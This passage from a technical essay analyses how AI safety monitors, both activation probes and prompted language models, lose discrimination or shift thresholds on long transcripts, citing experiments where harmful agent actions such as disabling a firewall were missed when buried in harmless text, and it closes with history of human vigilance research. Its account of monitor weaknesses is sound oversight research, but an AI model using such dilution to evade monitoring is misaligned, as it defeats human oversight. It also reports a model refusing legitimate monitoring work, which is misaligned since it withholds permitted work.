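Tests of real probes fit this pattern. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations where a mistake could do serious harm. Probes that combined token scores by attention, by averaging, or by weighting each token by its own score did best overall, probably because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text. Probes that used the maximum score or the highest rolling average did nearly as well on one of the medical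 datasets, where particular words may have been enough to reveal the stakes. The probe that read only the last token did consistently badly.

A compromise that needs no fixed windows comes from Anthropic. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained linear probes to detect requests for information about biological weapons. Averaging did poorly on long inputs, they explain, because the dangerous content may be a very small fraction of the text. They therefore kept the training method but changed how the probe scores a new prompt. It updates a moving average after every token,

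mₜ = ½sₜ + ½mₜ₋₁,

and the highest value of m becomes the score of the prompt. Starting from zero, one high-scoring token lifts m only halfway to its own score, whereas four in a row lift it 94% of the way. An isolated spike therefore counts for less than a suspicious phrase.

The two probes differ only in how they combine the token scores, so any difference in performance comes from that. Cunningham and colleagues compared them by the area under the ROC curve for false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, plotted on a logarithmic scale. The moving-average probe did better than a separate classifier that uses about 2% as much compute as the main model. The averaging probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses about 0.6% as much. The test mixed prompts of different lengths, so it supports the explanation about long inputs only indirectly.

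Dilution may also affect what a monitor learns. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, study detectors of false statements in model output, where the error may be confined to a few tokens. They analyse a network that takes the maximum of each learned feature across the text, so different features can draw on different tokens. They prove that if only s of T tokens are informative, taking the maximum instead of the average increases the squared size of the training signal by a factor that grows at least as fast as (T/s)². The proof covers only positive examples and assumes that uninformative tokens contribute nothing.

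Real harmless text contains misleading tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that wrongly flag discussions of game strategy as harmful intent because of a few striking terms. These probes already used a moving average that gives each new token a weight of one tenth, so smoothing doesn't necessarily prevent this error.

### Google's probes on prompts of a million tokens

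Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on much longer prompts. They trained their probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had 3,175 examples, none of them long: 1,928 attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 attacks spread over several turns. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the harmless ones by adding entire software repositories on related subjects to coding requests from the short test set. They made the long attacks in a similar way, but from harmful requests that they used nowhere else.

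For each type of probe, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They chose its threshold on the same validation data, again weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. This data contained only short prompts, so the threshold was not adjusted for longer ones.

Kramár and colleagues report only the error rates. The d′ and c columns below apply the standard formulas to those rates, using ordinary requests as the harmless cases:

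| Probe | Short: false alarms / misses | Long: false alarms / misses | d′, short → long | c, short → long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.05% / 13.7% | 0.5% / 99.1% | 3.4 → 0.2 | 0.61 → 2.48 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% / 11.4% | 13.6% / 1.7% | 3.5 → 3.2 | 0.56 → −0.51 |
| Attention | 0.3% / 10.0% | 0.0% / 87.9% | 4.0 → 2.1* | 0.73 → 2.20* |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 1.9% / 8.4% | 44.0% / 0.0% | 3.5 → 3.0* | 0.35 → −1.35* |

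The asterisks mark estimates that depend on the log-linear correction, because one of the long-prompt rates is zero. They assume 812 harmless long prompts and 231 long attacks. Kramár and colleagues list 1,718 long attacks for testing, but say only 436 remained after they removed those that overlapped with the training data. The miss rates in the table are all multiples of 1/231, so the final test probably used 231 attacks.

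The averaging probe lost nearly all of its discrimination on long prompts. On short prompts it caught 86% of attacks with about 1% false alarms. On long ones it caught about two of 231 attacks with 0.5% false alarms. With so few prompts flagged, the resulting d′ of 0.2 is not distinguishable from zero. The rise in c to 2.48 does not explain the missed attacks, because a probe that still discriminated well would have caught most of them at a 0.5% false-alarm rate.

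For the probe that uses the highest moving average, d′ fell only slightly while c moved by more than a full unit towards flagging, so this is mostly a threshold problem. A second set of thresholds, for which Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of the previous weight, supports this reading. With those thresholds, the probe had 4.2% false alarms and 4.8% misses on long prompts. Its d′ fell from 3.6 on short prompts to 3.4 on long ones, and its c fell from 0.89 to 0.03. (The two weightings may have selected different copies of the probe.) If d′ on long prompts is between 3.2 and 3.4, a threshold set for 1% false alarms at that length would catch roughly 81% to 86% of long attacks, not far below the 89% on short ones.

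At its old threshold, the probe that took the maximum over all tokens behaved much like the 100-step example. False alarms rose from 2% to 44%, and misses fell to zero. But the stricter threshold reduced false alarms on long prompts to 3.8% with only 2.2% misses, whereas in the example, bringing false alarms back down eliminated most of the hits.

One likely reason for the difference is that the attacks were easy to find. Ordinary program code seldom looks like a request for help with a cyberattack, and an attack contains many suspicious tokens rather than one. The long attacks also came from different requests than the short ones, so they may have been easier to recognise.

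The attention probe is harder to diagnose. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting leads to "overtriggering" on long inputs, but in their results the probe missed 87.9% of long attacks and flagged no harmless long prompts. Diluted weights would explain both results. It is unknown whether a lower threshold would have fixed the problem, because the probe also had no false alarms at the second threshold. Its true false-alarm rate could be far below what 812 cases can measure, and its d′ would then be well above 2.1.

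Kramár and colleagues also found a weakness in their linear probes that is unrelated to length. On 12 other datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for linear classifiers from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. This weakness makes comparisons between linear and attention probes unreliable, but it matters less when comparing one probe's results on short and long prompts.

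### Training on long prompts or combining scores differently

Kramár and colleagues tried two repairs that change how a probe ranks long prompts. One was to train the attention probe on long prompts as well as short ones. The other was to keep training only on short prompts but change how the probe combines token scores. Their preferred version computes an attention-weighted average in each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. Another version came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that takes the maximum and minimum of each feature across the text.

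| Probe | Long: false alarms / misses | Short: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, short training | 0.0% / 87.9% | 0.3% / 10.0% |
| Attention, long training | 1.2% / 1.3% | 0.6% / 9.4% |
| Highest ten-token attention average | 1.2% / 3.0% | 0.7% / 8.6% |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.7% / 4.8% | 0.1% / 9.7% |

Training on long prompts almost eliminated the misses and did little harm to performance on short prompts, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the specialised processors' memory, so the training software has to keep moving data in and out.

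The ten-token windows achieved nearly the same result without any long training data. Their d′ was 3.8 on short prompts and 4.1 on long ones. The two sets of prompts contained different attacks, which probably explains the apparent improvement, since adding a million tokens of code should not make an attack easier to find. The AlphaEvolve probe had some indirect help from long prompts, because the error rates that guided the search included results on them.

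Prompted language models, which don't explicitly combine token scores in this way, had mixed results on the same prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%.

These repairs may not work as well on agent transcripts. Each long test input was one prompt with a single request in it, whereas an agent's transcript contains many actions, and harm may build up over several of them. The test also had no long prompts full of harmless security work. A transcript from a security firm's agent could contain thousands of commands that resemble an attack, which would make the one unauthorised command hard to find. The ten-token probe flagged 6.7% of short harmless security questions, about ten times its false-alarm rate on ordinary short requests. If a transcript contained 100 such passages and the probe's errors on them were independent, the probe would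 almost certainly raise at least one false alarm.

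## Language models reading long transcripts

A probe combines its token scores by a known rule, so an operator can work out why a long transcript scores differently from a short one. A prompted language model reads the whole transcript and returns one verdict, and nobody can see how it weighed the parts. Language models also become less reliable on long inputs. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) gave models deliberately simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words, and found that performance fell as the input grew, often unevenly.

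A monitor that handles long transcripts badly could miss more harmful actions or become suspicious of harmless ones. Experiments have found both.

### More misses after 800,000 tokens

In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors of coding agents, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. They built two kinds of long transcript. For one, they added an obviously harmful command to a tool call in a clean session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For the other, they took a transcript of an agent maliciously disabling a firewall, from a test set called MonitorBench, and joined it to clean Claude Code sessions. The harmful part stayed the same while the harmless text around it grew.

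The prompt described the harmful behaviour to look for and the legitimate activity to ignore, and each model had to begin its answer with true or false. On the MonitorBench transcripts, the models missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as without it. In long sessions, they also missed more of the obvious commands, and none of the three models caught them all.

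These ratios are a poor measure of how much the monitors changed, because a model that misses almost nothing in short transcripts can miss harmful actions 30 times as often in long ones and still catch most of them.

Martin and Roger tried several repairs:

- **More reasoning** usually raised the hit rate. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning caught only 5% of the harmful actions. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning lost much less. However, GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the harmless text came first, and Opus 4.6 did not use the larger budget it had.
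- **Reminders** after each tool call to look for harmful actions helped with the obvious commands. They did not help with the subtler MonitorBench actions when 300,000 harmless tokens stood on either side.
- **More frequent checks** also caught more. Here the monitor read the transcript as it stood at successive points in the run, so it saw some harmful actions soon after they happened.
- **Fine-tuning** GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token transcripts with one-line attacks greatly improved its results on the very similar obvious commands, but produced no statistically significant gain on MonitorBench. Training on artificial company records, such as spending approvals, helped slightly with the obvious commands and made the MonitorBench results worse.

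Some of these repairs may have moved the threshold as well as improving discrimination. A reminder to look for harm could make a model more likely to flag any transcript, harmful or not, and repeated checks give a harmless transcript more chances to trigger a false alarm. An operator would therefore have to measure the false-alarm rate before attributing the extra hits to better discrimination.

### Two explanations under the same cap

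Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt to keep false alarms on clean transcripts below 2%, though they did not measure the rate precisely. This cap rules out a monitor that flags everything, but it does not explain why the hit rate fell.

Suppose that a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in short transcripts with 1.5% false alarms, and that its hit rate falls to 60% in long ones. The false-alarm rate in long transcripts then depends on the cause:

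| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short transcripts | 95% | 1.5% | 3.81 | 0.26 |
| Long, if only the threshold moved | 60% | 0.02% | 3.81 | 1.65 |
| Long, if the threshold and harmless scores stayed put | 60% | 1.5% | 2.42 | 0.96 |

Both long-transcript rates are below 2%, so the cap doesn't distinguish between them. If only the threshold moved, lowering it would recover all the lost hits. If discrimination weakened, returning to a 95% hit rate would require flagging 22% of harmless transcripts.

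Running each monitor on 300 clean, full-length transcripts would be a fairly small addition to the experiment and would distinguish these two cases. A monitor with a 1.5% false-alarm rate would flag 4.5 of them on average and would have about a 1% chance of flagging none. A monitor with a 0.02% rate would almost certainly flag none. At 800,000 tokens per transcript, the test would take about 240 million tokens per model. Identifying a partial loss of discrimination would take more transcripts.

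One of Martin and Roger's results points to weaker discrimination. When they moved the obvious command to different places in a long session, the models missed it most often in the middle. Removing the command leaves the same clean session wherever it was placed, so the false-alarm rate was the same for every position and d′ was lower in the middle. A threshold that depended only on length would affect every position equally, so it could not cause this difference. At least some commands therefore became harder for the models to distinguish from their surroundings, though this result doesn't show how much of the overall rise in misses came from the threshold.

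### More suspicion at 50,000 tokens

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, reported the opposite error in much shorter transcripts. They tested seven models from Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families on a task from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which an agent does an ordinary job and sometimes also a hidden harmful one. In this task, the agent reads a user's emails to find out how much she owes her friends, then pays them.

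The experimenters lengthened harmless runs by adding searches through emails and files, giving six length ranges from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They created four kinds of violation: paying a misspelled address, paying the wrong person for a given role, splitting a prohibited transfer into smaller ones, and spending from a budget that the user had ruled out. Each harmful transcript had a matching harmless version. The monitor read each whole transcript and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

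Their main measure is the suspicion gap,

Δ = mean score of harmful transcripts − mean score of harmless transcripts.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap fell to almost zero in transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues report that beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher scores than harmful ones. They call this paranoia and suggest that a model defaults to rating transcripts as suspicious when it can't keep track of so many facts.

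Length explains only part of this pattern. When transcripts involved the wrong recipient or the wrong budget, Sonnet 4.5 separated harmful from harmless ones poorly at every length. Its discrimination fell most for misspelled addresses and split transfers.

The content of the transcripts also changed as they grew. In the misspelled-address transcripts, the share of added material rose from 10% between 20,000 and 30,000 tokens to 47% in the next range up. In the wrong-recipient transcripts, it rose from 2% to 47%. Under the monitor's scoring guide, information gathering that serves no apparent purpose for the task gets a 4, and many of the added searches fit that description, although under the same prompt access to available information is never suspicious. The monitor may have been following its scoring guide rather than losing track. If it scored each transcript by the worst thing it found,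 the searches alone could earn both twins a 4 and eliminate the difference between their scores.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also collapsed for split transfers, where added material made up only 6% of even the longest transcripts. Those results are harder to interpret because Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge every split-transfer transcript up to 40,000 tokens and 80% to 87% of the longer ones, apparently because it mistook the request for one seeking help with money laundering.

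### Does AUROC miss the paranoia?

Yang and colleagues argue that AUROC misses this failure and that the suspicion gap captures it. A simple example shows when the two measures disagree. Suppose that every harmless short transcript scores 1 and every harmful one scores 3:

| Change in long transcripts | Harmless score | Harmful score | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both rise by 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
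| Both rise by 3, but the scale stops at 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rise by 4, but the scale stops at 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only harmless scores rise, by 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

If all scores rise by the same amount, both measures stay the same until scores reach the top of the scale. If the scores of harmless transcripts catch up with those of harmful ones, both measures fall. The measures give different results only in the middle row, where the gap has halved but doesn't reflect a loss of discrimination, because a threshold between 4 and 5 would still separate the transcripts perfectly.

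The gap also doesn't reflect how much scores vary. A gap of 1.5 corresponds to a d′ of 3 if the standard deviation is 0.5, but to a d′ of 1 if it is 1.5. The gap can also be zero even when AUROC isn't 0.5. If every harmless transcript scores 3, while two thirds of the harmful ones score 4 and the rest score 1, the averages are equal but AUROC is 0.67.

Paranoia shows most directly in the average score of harmless transcripts, or in their false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues plot the average scores separately for each model, which is more informative than the gap. They also plot AUROC by length, without stating values, and describe the results of their repair as generally more consistent than the baseline's. The repair would not have changed those curves if the failure had no effect on AUROC.

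They describe the repair as restoring "calibration", which usually means that a monitor's scores match how often transcripts are harmful. But a monitor that scores harmless transcripts as high as their harmful counterparts has a ranking problem, so an operator who took the word literally and adjusted the threshold would gain almost nothing.

### Extracting facts before judging

In the repair, one model reads the whole transcript and extracts the relevant facts into a short record called a ledger, and another model scores the ledger without seeing the transcript. On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this raised the gap from about zero to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation, though the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex kinds.

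The ledger did more than shorten the text the monitor read. For each kind of violation, the extraction prompt specified what to check, such as whether the recipient matched the user's instruction. For three of the four kinds, it also required a PASS or FAIL verdict. The scoring guide then assigned 1 to a PASS and at least 4 to a clear FAIL, so a correct verdict at the first stage was enough to produce a gap of about 3. The baseline monitor had to look for anything suspicious. Naming the right check had greatly improved Xu's monitors on short exchanges, so it may explain much of the improvement here too.

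For split transfers, the ledger listed payments without a verdict, and the second model sometimes failed to recognise the pattern as harmful. Refusals could also inflate the results, because any ledger containing a refusal automatically scores 5 under the scoring guide. If harmful transcripts led to more refusals than harmless ones, the gap between their scores would grow even if judgment had not improved.

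Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, ran a fairer comparison. Their ledger writer recorded what the agent did without knowing which rule a later reader would check. The reader, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, received the same rule whether it read the ledger, the full transcript or a log of every action with its result. It scored its suspicion from 1 to 10, which allows AUROC to be calculated. The table shows results for rules that combine several facts on SHADE-Arena, and for rules in plain wording on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents:

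| What the reader received | AUROC, SHADE-Arena | AUROC, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | 0.777 | 0.920 |
| Ledger and full action log | 0.691 | 0.789 |
| Full action log | 0.678 | 0.848 |
| Full transcript | 0.703 | 0.769 |

Adding the log to the ledger removed no evidence, and the agents' actions and the rules stayed the same, so the drop in AUROC means the reader ranked the same cases less well when it had more to read. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing cleanly that extra context weakens a prompted monitor's discrimination.

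AUROC fell by more on τ-bench, where logs average only about 3,000 tokens, than on SHADE-Arena, where they average about 29,000, so length in tokens may not explain the drop. Logs of either length may contain details that distract a small model. On SHADE-Arena, the ledger's advantage disappeared when the model reading the full transcript first listed the relevant actions, excluding checks that ran out of output space. As in Martin and Roger's tests, reasoning helped the model catch some of what it had overlooked.

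With thresholds meant to keep false alarms at or below 10%, the 12-billion-parameter model caught 60% of SHADE-Arena violations from ledgers but only 6% from full transcripts. If the scores for harmful and harmless transcripts were normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC on full transcripts would imply a catch rate of about 30%. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the model gave its highest scores to many harmless transcripts, in which case no threshold would catch a useful number of violations while keeping false alarms low.

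Shortening the input can weaken discrimination. On transcripts of agents operating a computer, the ledger reader had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the same model reading everything, because the ledger often omitted evidence in file contents and command output. However, Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, found that monitors often do better with less information. They propose having one monitor select relevant excerpts for another to score, which keeps the original wording, but the second monitor can still miss evidence that the first leaves out.

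### Two models out of seven

Xu also ran a longer version of the test in which a monitor decides whether a service's answer to one customer contains another customer's data. The monitor read an agent's session of 2 to 64 turns, including tool calls and their results, with the answer in the middle.

When the monitor saw a single run, average balanced accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. It had to stay there because the extra turns contained no evidence about the leak. When the monitor saw two runs and had a rule for comparing them, the average appeared to decline slightly, from 90.0% on single-turn exchanges to 86.3% at 16 turns.

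None of the seven models followed that average. Between 2 and 64 turns, five stayed about level or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points and ended barely better than chance. Their results on short sessions did not predict these losses. If each condition had 80 sessions of each kind, as in most of Xu's tests, a drop of 39 points is too large to be random variation, though changes of a few points could be.

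The two runs still contained the answer at 64 turns, so these two models failed to use available evidence. It is less clear whether they lost discrimination, because they returned only "approve" or "block" and Xu summarises the length sweep by balanced accuracy. Suppose a monitor starts with 98% hits and 2% false alarms, and its balanced accuracy falls from 98% to 59%. It could now have 59% hits and 41% false alarms, with d′ down from 4.1 to 0.5, or 18% hits and almost no false alarms, with d′ unchanged. Separate hit and false-alarm rates would distinguish these cases.

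Sorting existing transcripts by length provides weaker evidence, because the longer ones record different cases. In *StepShield* (2026), a language-model judge's early-intervention rate fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. But the rate fell for all four detectors tested, and by the smallest proportion for the language model, so the longer runs may have been harder for reasons other than length. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) found no general decline in runs of 11 steps or more, but its mix of tasks also changed with length. A finance benchmark supplied 48 of the 78 shortest runs and 13 of the 58 longest.

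*StepShield* also varied how much history the judge received for the same runs. The early-intervention rate was 0.52 with only the current step, 0.59 when the five preceding steps were added, and 0.55 with the full history. These differences are small and are reported without false-alarm rates.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

More misses and more suspicion can come from the same change. Suppose that a monitor scores transcripts from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 12 and flags those above 70. In long transcripts, harmless and harmful scores move towards each other:

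| Transcripts | Average harmless score | Average harmful score | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25 | 90 | 95% | 0.01% |
| Long | 44 | 73 | 60% | 1.5% |

The same loss of discrimination would look different depending on how it was measured. Comparing average scores, as Yang and colleagues did, would show harmless transcripts being rated as more suspicious and the gap between harmful and harmless transcripts shrinking from 65 to 29. Recording only verdicts, as Martin and Roger did, would show misses rising from 5% to 40% while false alarms stayed under 2%.

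This example can't explain a gap of zero, because a monitor that scores harmful and harmless transcripts alike would flag both about equally rarely. Differences between the experiments probably matter too. Martin and Roger added genuine coding sessions and told the monitor which legitimate activity to ignore, while Yang and colleagues added searches that their scoring guide could treat as suspicious. *TRACE* (2026) similarly found that its monitor's misses came mostly from harm visible only by connecting several steps, while its false alarms came mostly from harmless content with security terms such as "webshell". Whether misses or false alarms increase with transcript length may therefore depend on what the added text contains.

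The effect of long context may also depend on the model. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested how often agents refused harmful requests as their context grew to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10%. Refusing a request is a different decision from flagging a transcript, but the result makes it plausible that long context makes some monitors more likely to flag and others less likely.

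Reconciling the findings would require graded scores for the same harmful transcripts and matched harmless versions at every length. The harmless versions are needed to tell whether a judge is detecting harm or just flagging often. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into clean customer-support runs and showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the request and the final reply. The judge appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of four types of fault that did not affect the reply. But its input was identical to that from the clean runs, so it must have flagged those just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those types and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

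Testing at several thresholds matters as well. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.59 after 90 minutes per audit. Lowering the threshold from 54% to 30% confidence in sabotage raised the hit rate from 51% to 82%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 31% to 73%. Moving the threshold clearly would not make these audits reliable. But the study did not include short versions of the same transcripts, so length may have little to do with the poor result.

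The experimenter should also test each kind of added text, coding sessions and email searches, with each prompt. If the searches raise the scores of harmless transcripts only under the scoring guide that penalises searches, the operator should rewrite the guide. If the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts rise together, a higher threshold for long transcripts would be enough. If the two sets of scores converge with both kinds of text and both prompts, the operator would have to improve the monitor or shorten what it reads.

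## Why people miss more signals as a watch goes on

People who watch for rare events miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists call this fall in the hit rate the vigilance decrement. Since the early 1960s they have disagreed over whether observers get worse at telling signals from everything else (a lower d′) or only become less willing to report them (a higher c). Most recent experiments suggest that observers become less willing to report signals and also stop watching altogether at times, which neither d′ nor c describes.

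### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British aircrews were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he imitated the job in a laboratory. Observers watched a thin line move around a white background in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. Over a two-hour watch, detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

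Mackworth, who published the results in 1948, also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay close attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In two of them, the hit rate fell from around 70% to just over 50% within 80 to 120 minutes.

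For the first 15 years, researchers mostly counted hits. They assumed that a false alarm was a guess by someone who had detected nothing, so they used the false-alarm rate to estimate how many hits were lucky guesses and subtracted those. On this view, the false-alarm rate did not reflect how much evidence an observer needed before reporting a signal.

### A stricter criterion or weaker discrimination?

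The British psychologist Donald Broadbent challenged this view at a symposium in 1961. Another participant had noticed that practice raised correct detections and lowered false ones, and supposed that observers had become stricter. Broadbent used the two distributions of signal detection theory to show that a stricter criterion would have lowered both rates, so practice must have moved the distributions apart. He suspected that the decline during a watch came instead from a change in the criterion.

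Two papers in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers became stricter about reporting signals over time while d′ held steady, although the hit rate in their experiments did not decline. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had observers watch for brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand, and found that d′ fell even in forced-choice tests, where reluctance to report a signal can't affect the result.

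Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was sometimes slightly brighter. Observers answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. Again d′ did not fall. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity declines only in tasks that need difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had seen a decline in versions of their task ranging from easy (d′ of 3) to hard (d′ of 1), and Broadbent and Gregory's flashes were of middling difficulty.

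By 1970, John Swets and Alfred Kristofferson had listed more than ten studies in which d′ did not fall during the watch. Most of the evidence that it did fall came from studies using the smoothly moving clock. In 1977, Swets reviewed about 30 newer studies and found that people's criterion consistently became stricter. This shift often explained the whole decline in hits. Where d′ did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%.

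### Comparing events with a remembered standard

According to Raja Parasuraman's 1979 analysis, the tasks in which d′ fell had two features in common. They were successive tasks, in which the observer must compare each event with a standard held in memory, and they had a high event rate. In other tasks, everything needed for the judgment is shown at once, as when an observer judges whether one of two lights is dimmer. A high event rate meant more than about one event every 2.5 seconds, counting harmless events as well as targets.

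Parasuraman tested this with sounds. In the successive task, listeners heard a series of identical tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder. In the other task, they heard bursts of noise and had to notice when one contained a tone. Events came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes, with the same share of targets at both speeds. Listeners rated their confidence after every event, so he could draw ROC curves.

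Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, as they would if the criterion had become stricter. Only listeners who judged loudness at the faster rate also lost sensitivity. But the tasks also differed in that only one hid the target in noise, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with two flashing lights. Sensitivity fell when the target was a slight dimming of both lights, which observers could notice only by remembering the usual brightness, but not when only one light dimmed.

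A 1995 meta-analysis by See, Howe, Warm and Dember tested the rule more broadly, using 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. They calculated the fall in sensitivity from the first to the last period of each watch and divided it by the square root of the error variance for the time effect, so an effect of 0.7 is not a fall of 0.7 in d′. They also separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness, from symbolic ones, such as spotting the digit zero.

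| Comparison | Event rate | Stimuli | Conditions | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both items on display | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Both items on display | Low | Symbolic | 1 | 0.00 |
| Both items on display | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Both items on display | High | Symbolic | 30 | 0.47 |
| Remembered standard | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Remembered standard | Low | Symbolic | 3 | 0.78 |
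| Remembered standard | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
| Remembered standard | High | Symbolic | 5 | 0.76 |

The published overall average was 0.71. (The rows cover 136 conditions and average 0.64 when weighted by number of conditions, so the published figure probably uses different weights.) Sensory tasks with a remembered standard fit Parasuraman's rule, since the loss was about twice as large at high event rates. The other rows do not fit it, because sensitivity also fell in many tasks that needed no remembered standard, and the largest average came from slow tasks of this kind, although from only seven conditions. See and colleagues concluded that the loss was real and much more widespread than previously thought.

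That conclusion depends on how the original studies measured sensitivity. Some used A′, an estimate of the area under the ROC curve that needs only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. In simulations from 2021, McCarley, Yamani and Gyles found that A′ declines when the criterion moves away from neutral, even if the true d′ stays the same. Some of the average loss in measured sensitivity may therefore be due to a criterion shift.

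### False alarms near zero

David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued more generally in 2016 that many modern vigilance tasks are so short or easy that false alarms start near zero, and that this floor effect makes a stricter criterion look like lost sensitivity.

Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the non-targets were all everyday objects. For the other, lures (words for creatures without four legs) replaced some of the objects and were as common as targets. When the researchers counted all non-targets, observers in both groups became stricter and lost sensitivity over time. When they compared targets with lures alone, observers still became stricter but no longer showed a loss of sensitivity.

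A hypothetical case shows how one set of responses can give both results. Suppose targets score 2 on average and lures 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold rises from 1 to 1.5 during the watch. Lures make up a tenth of the non-target words, and the rest never cause a false alarm.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reported | 84% | 69% |
| Lures reported | 16% | 7% |
| All non-targets reported | 1.6% | 0.7% |
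| d′ for targets and lures | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| d′ for targets and all non-targets | 3.15 | 2.97 |

The observer discriminates equally well throughout, but d′ falls when the experimenter includes the easy words.

Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) defended the older view in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, pointing out that very low false-alarm rates distort measures of both the criterion and sensitivity. They are right, so these low rates make the older results ambiguous but don't show that only the criterion changed. Thomson and colleagues needed the lure experiment to get past this ambiguity.

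Fraulini and colleagues also objected that Thomson and colleagues had examined only lures and targets in that experiment. Ordinary words, lures and targets form three distributions, which allow two criteria and three measures of sensitivity. But participants made only one decision, whether to respond, and the lures were the only non-targets likely to cause enough false alarms to measure. Another objection was that the many easy words would have used up the mental resources people needed to tell targets from lures. If so, d′ for targets and lures should have fallen, but it did not.

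Fraulini and colleagues' doubts about how far the result generalises are stronger. Participants did the task online and unsupervised, for only 12 minutes. They also judged the meanings of words, while most evidence for a loss of sensitivity comes from sensory tasks. The short duration matters least, since Fraulini and colleagues cite an experiment in which sensitivity fell within five minutes. But one experiment with animal names can't show that people never become worse at detecting a faint tone.

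### Lapses of attention

Both sides were mostly arguing about observers who are paying attention. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett had suggested in 1963 that observers also decide, from moment to moment, whether to watch the display. Someone who looks away, dozes off for a second or starts thinking about dinner has a lapse, during which their response no longer depends on what is on the screen.

Lapses of attention cause people to miss even obvious targets. An observer who is inattentive 10% of the time, and reports nothing during those moments, can detect at most 90% of targets, however bright or loud they are.

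Lapses also distort the standard measures of sensitivity (d′) and decision threshold (c). Suppose an attentive observer has 95% hits and 5% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0. If lapses then take up a tenth of the watch, hits fall to 85.5% and false alarms to 4.5%. The formulas now give a d′ of 2.75 and a c of 0.32. The observer appears less sensitive and stricter, even though neither sensitivity nor threshold has changed during the time the observer is watching.

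One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are too few to separate these causes. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, explain the alternative, which is to vary the strength of the stimulus and plot how often people say yes at each strength. The result is an S-shaped curve called a psychometric function. In their model, the chance of a yes to a stimulus of strength x is

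P(yes) = (1 − λ) × Φ((x − k) / σ) + λ × g.

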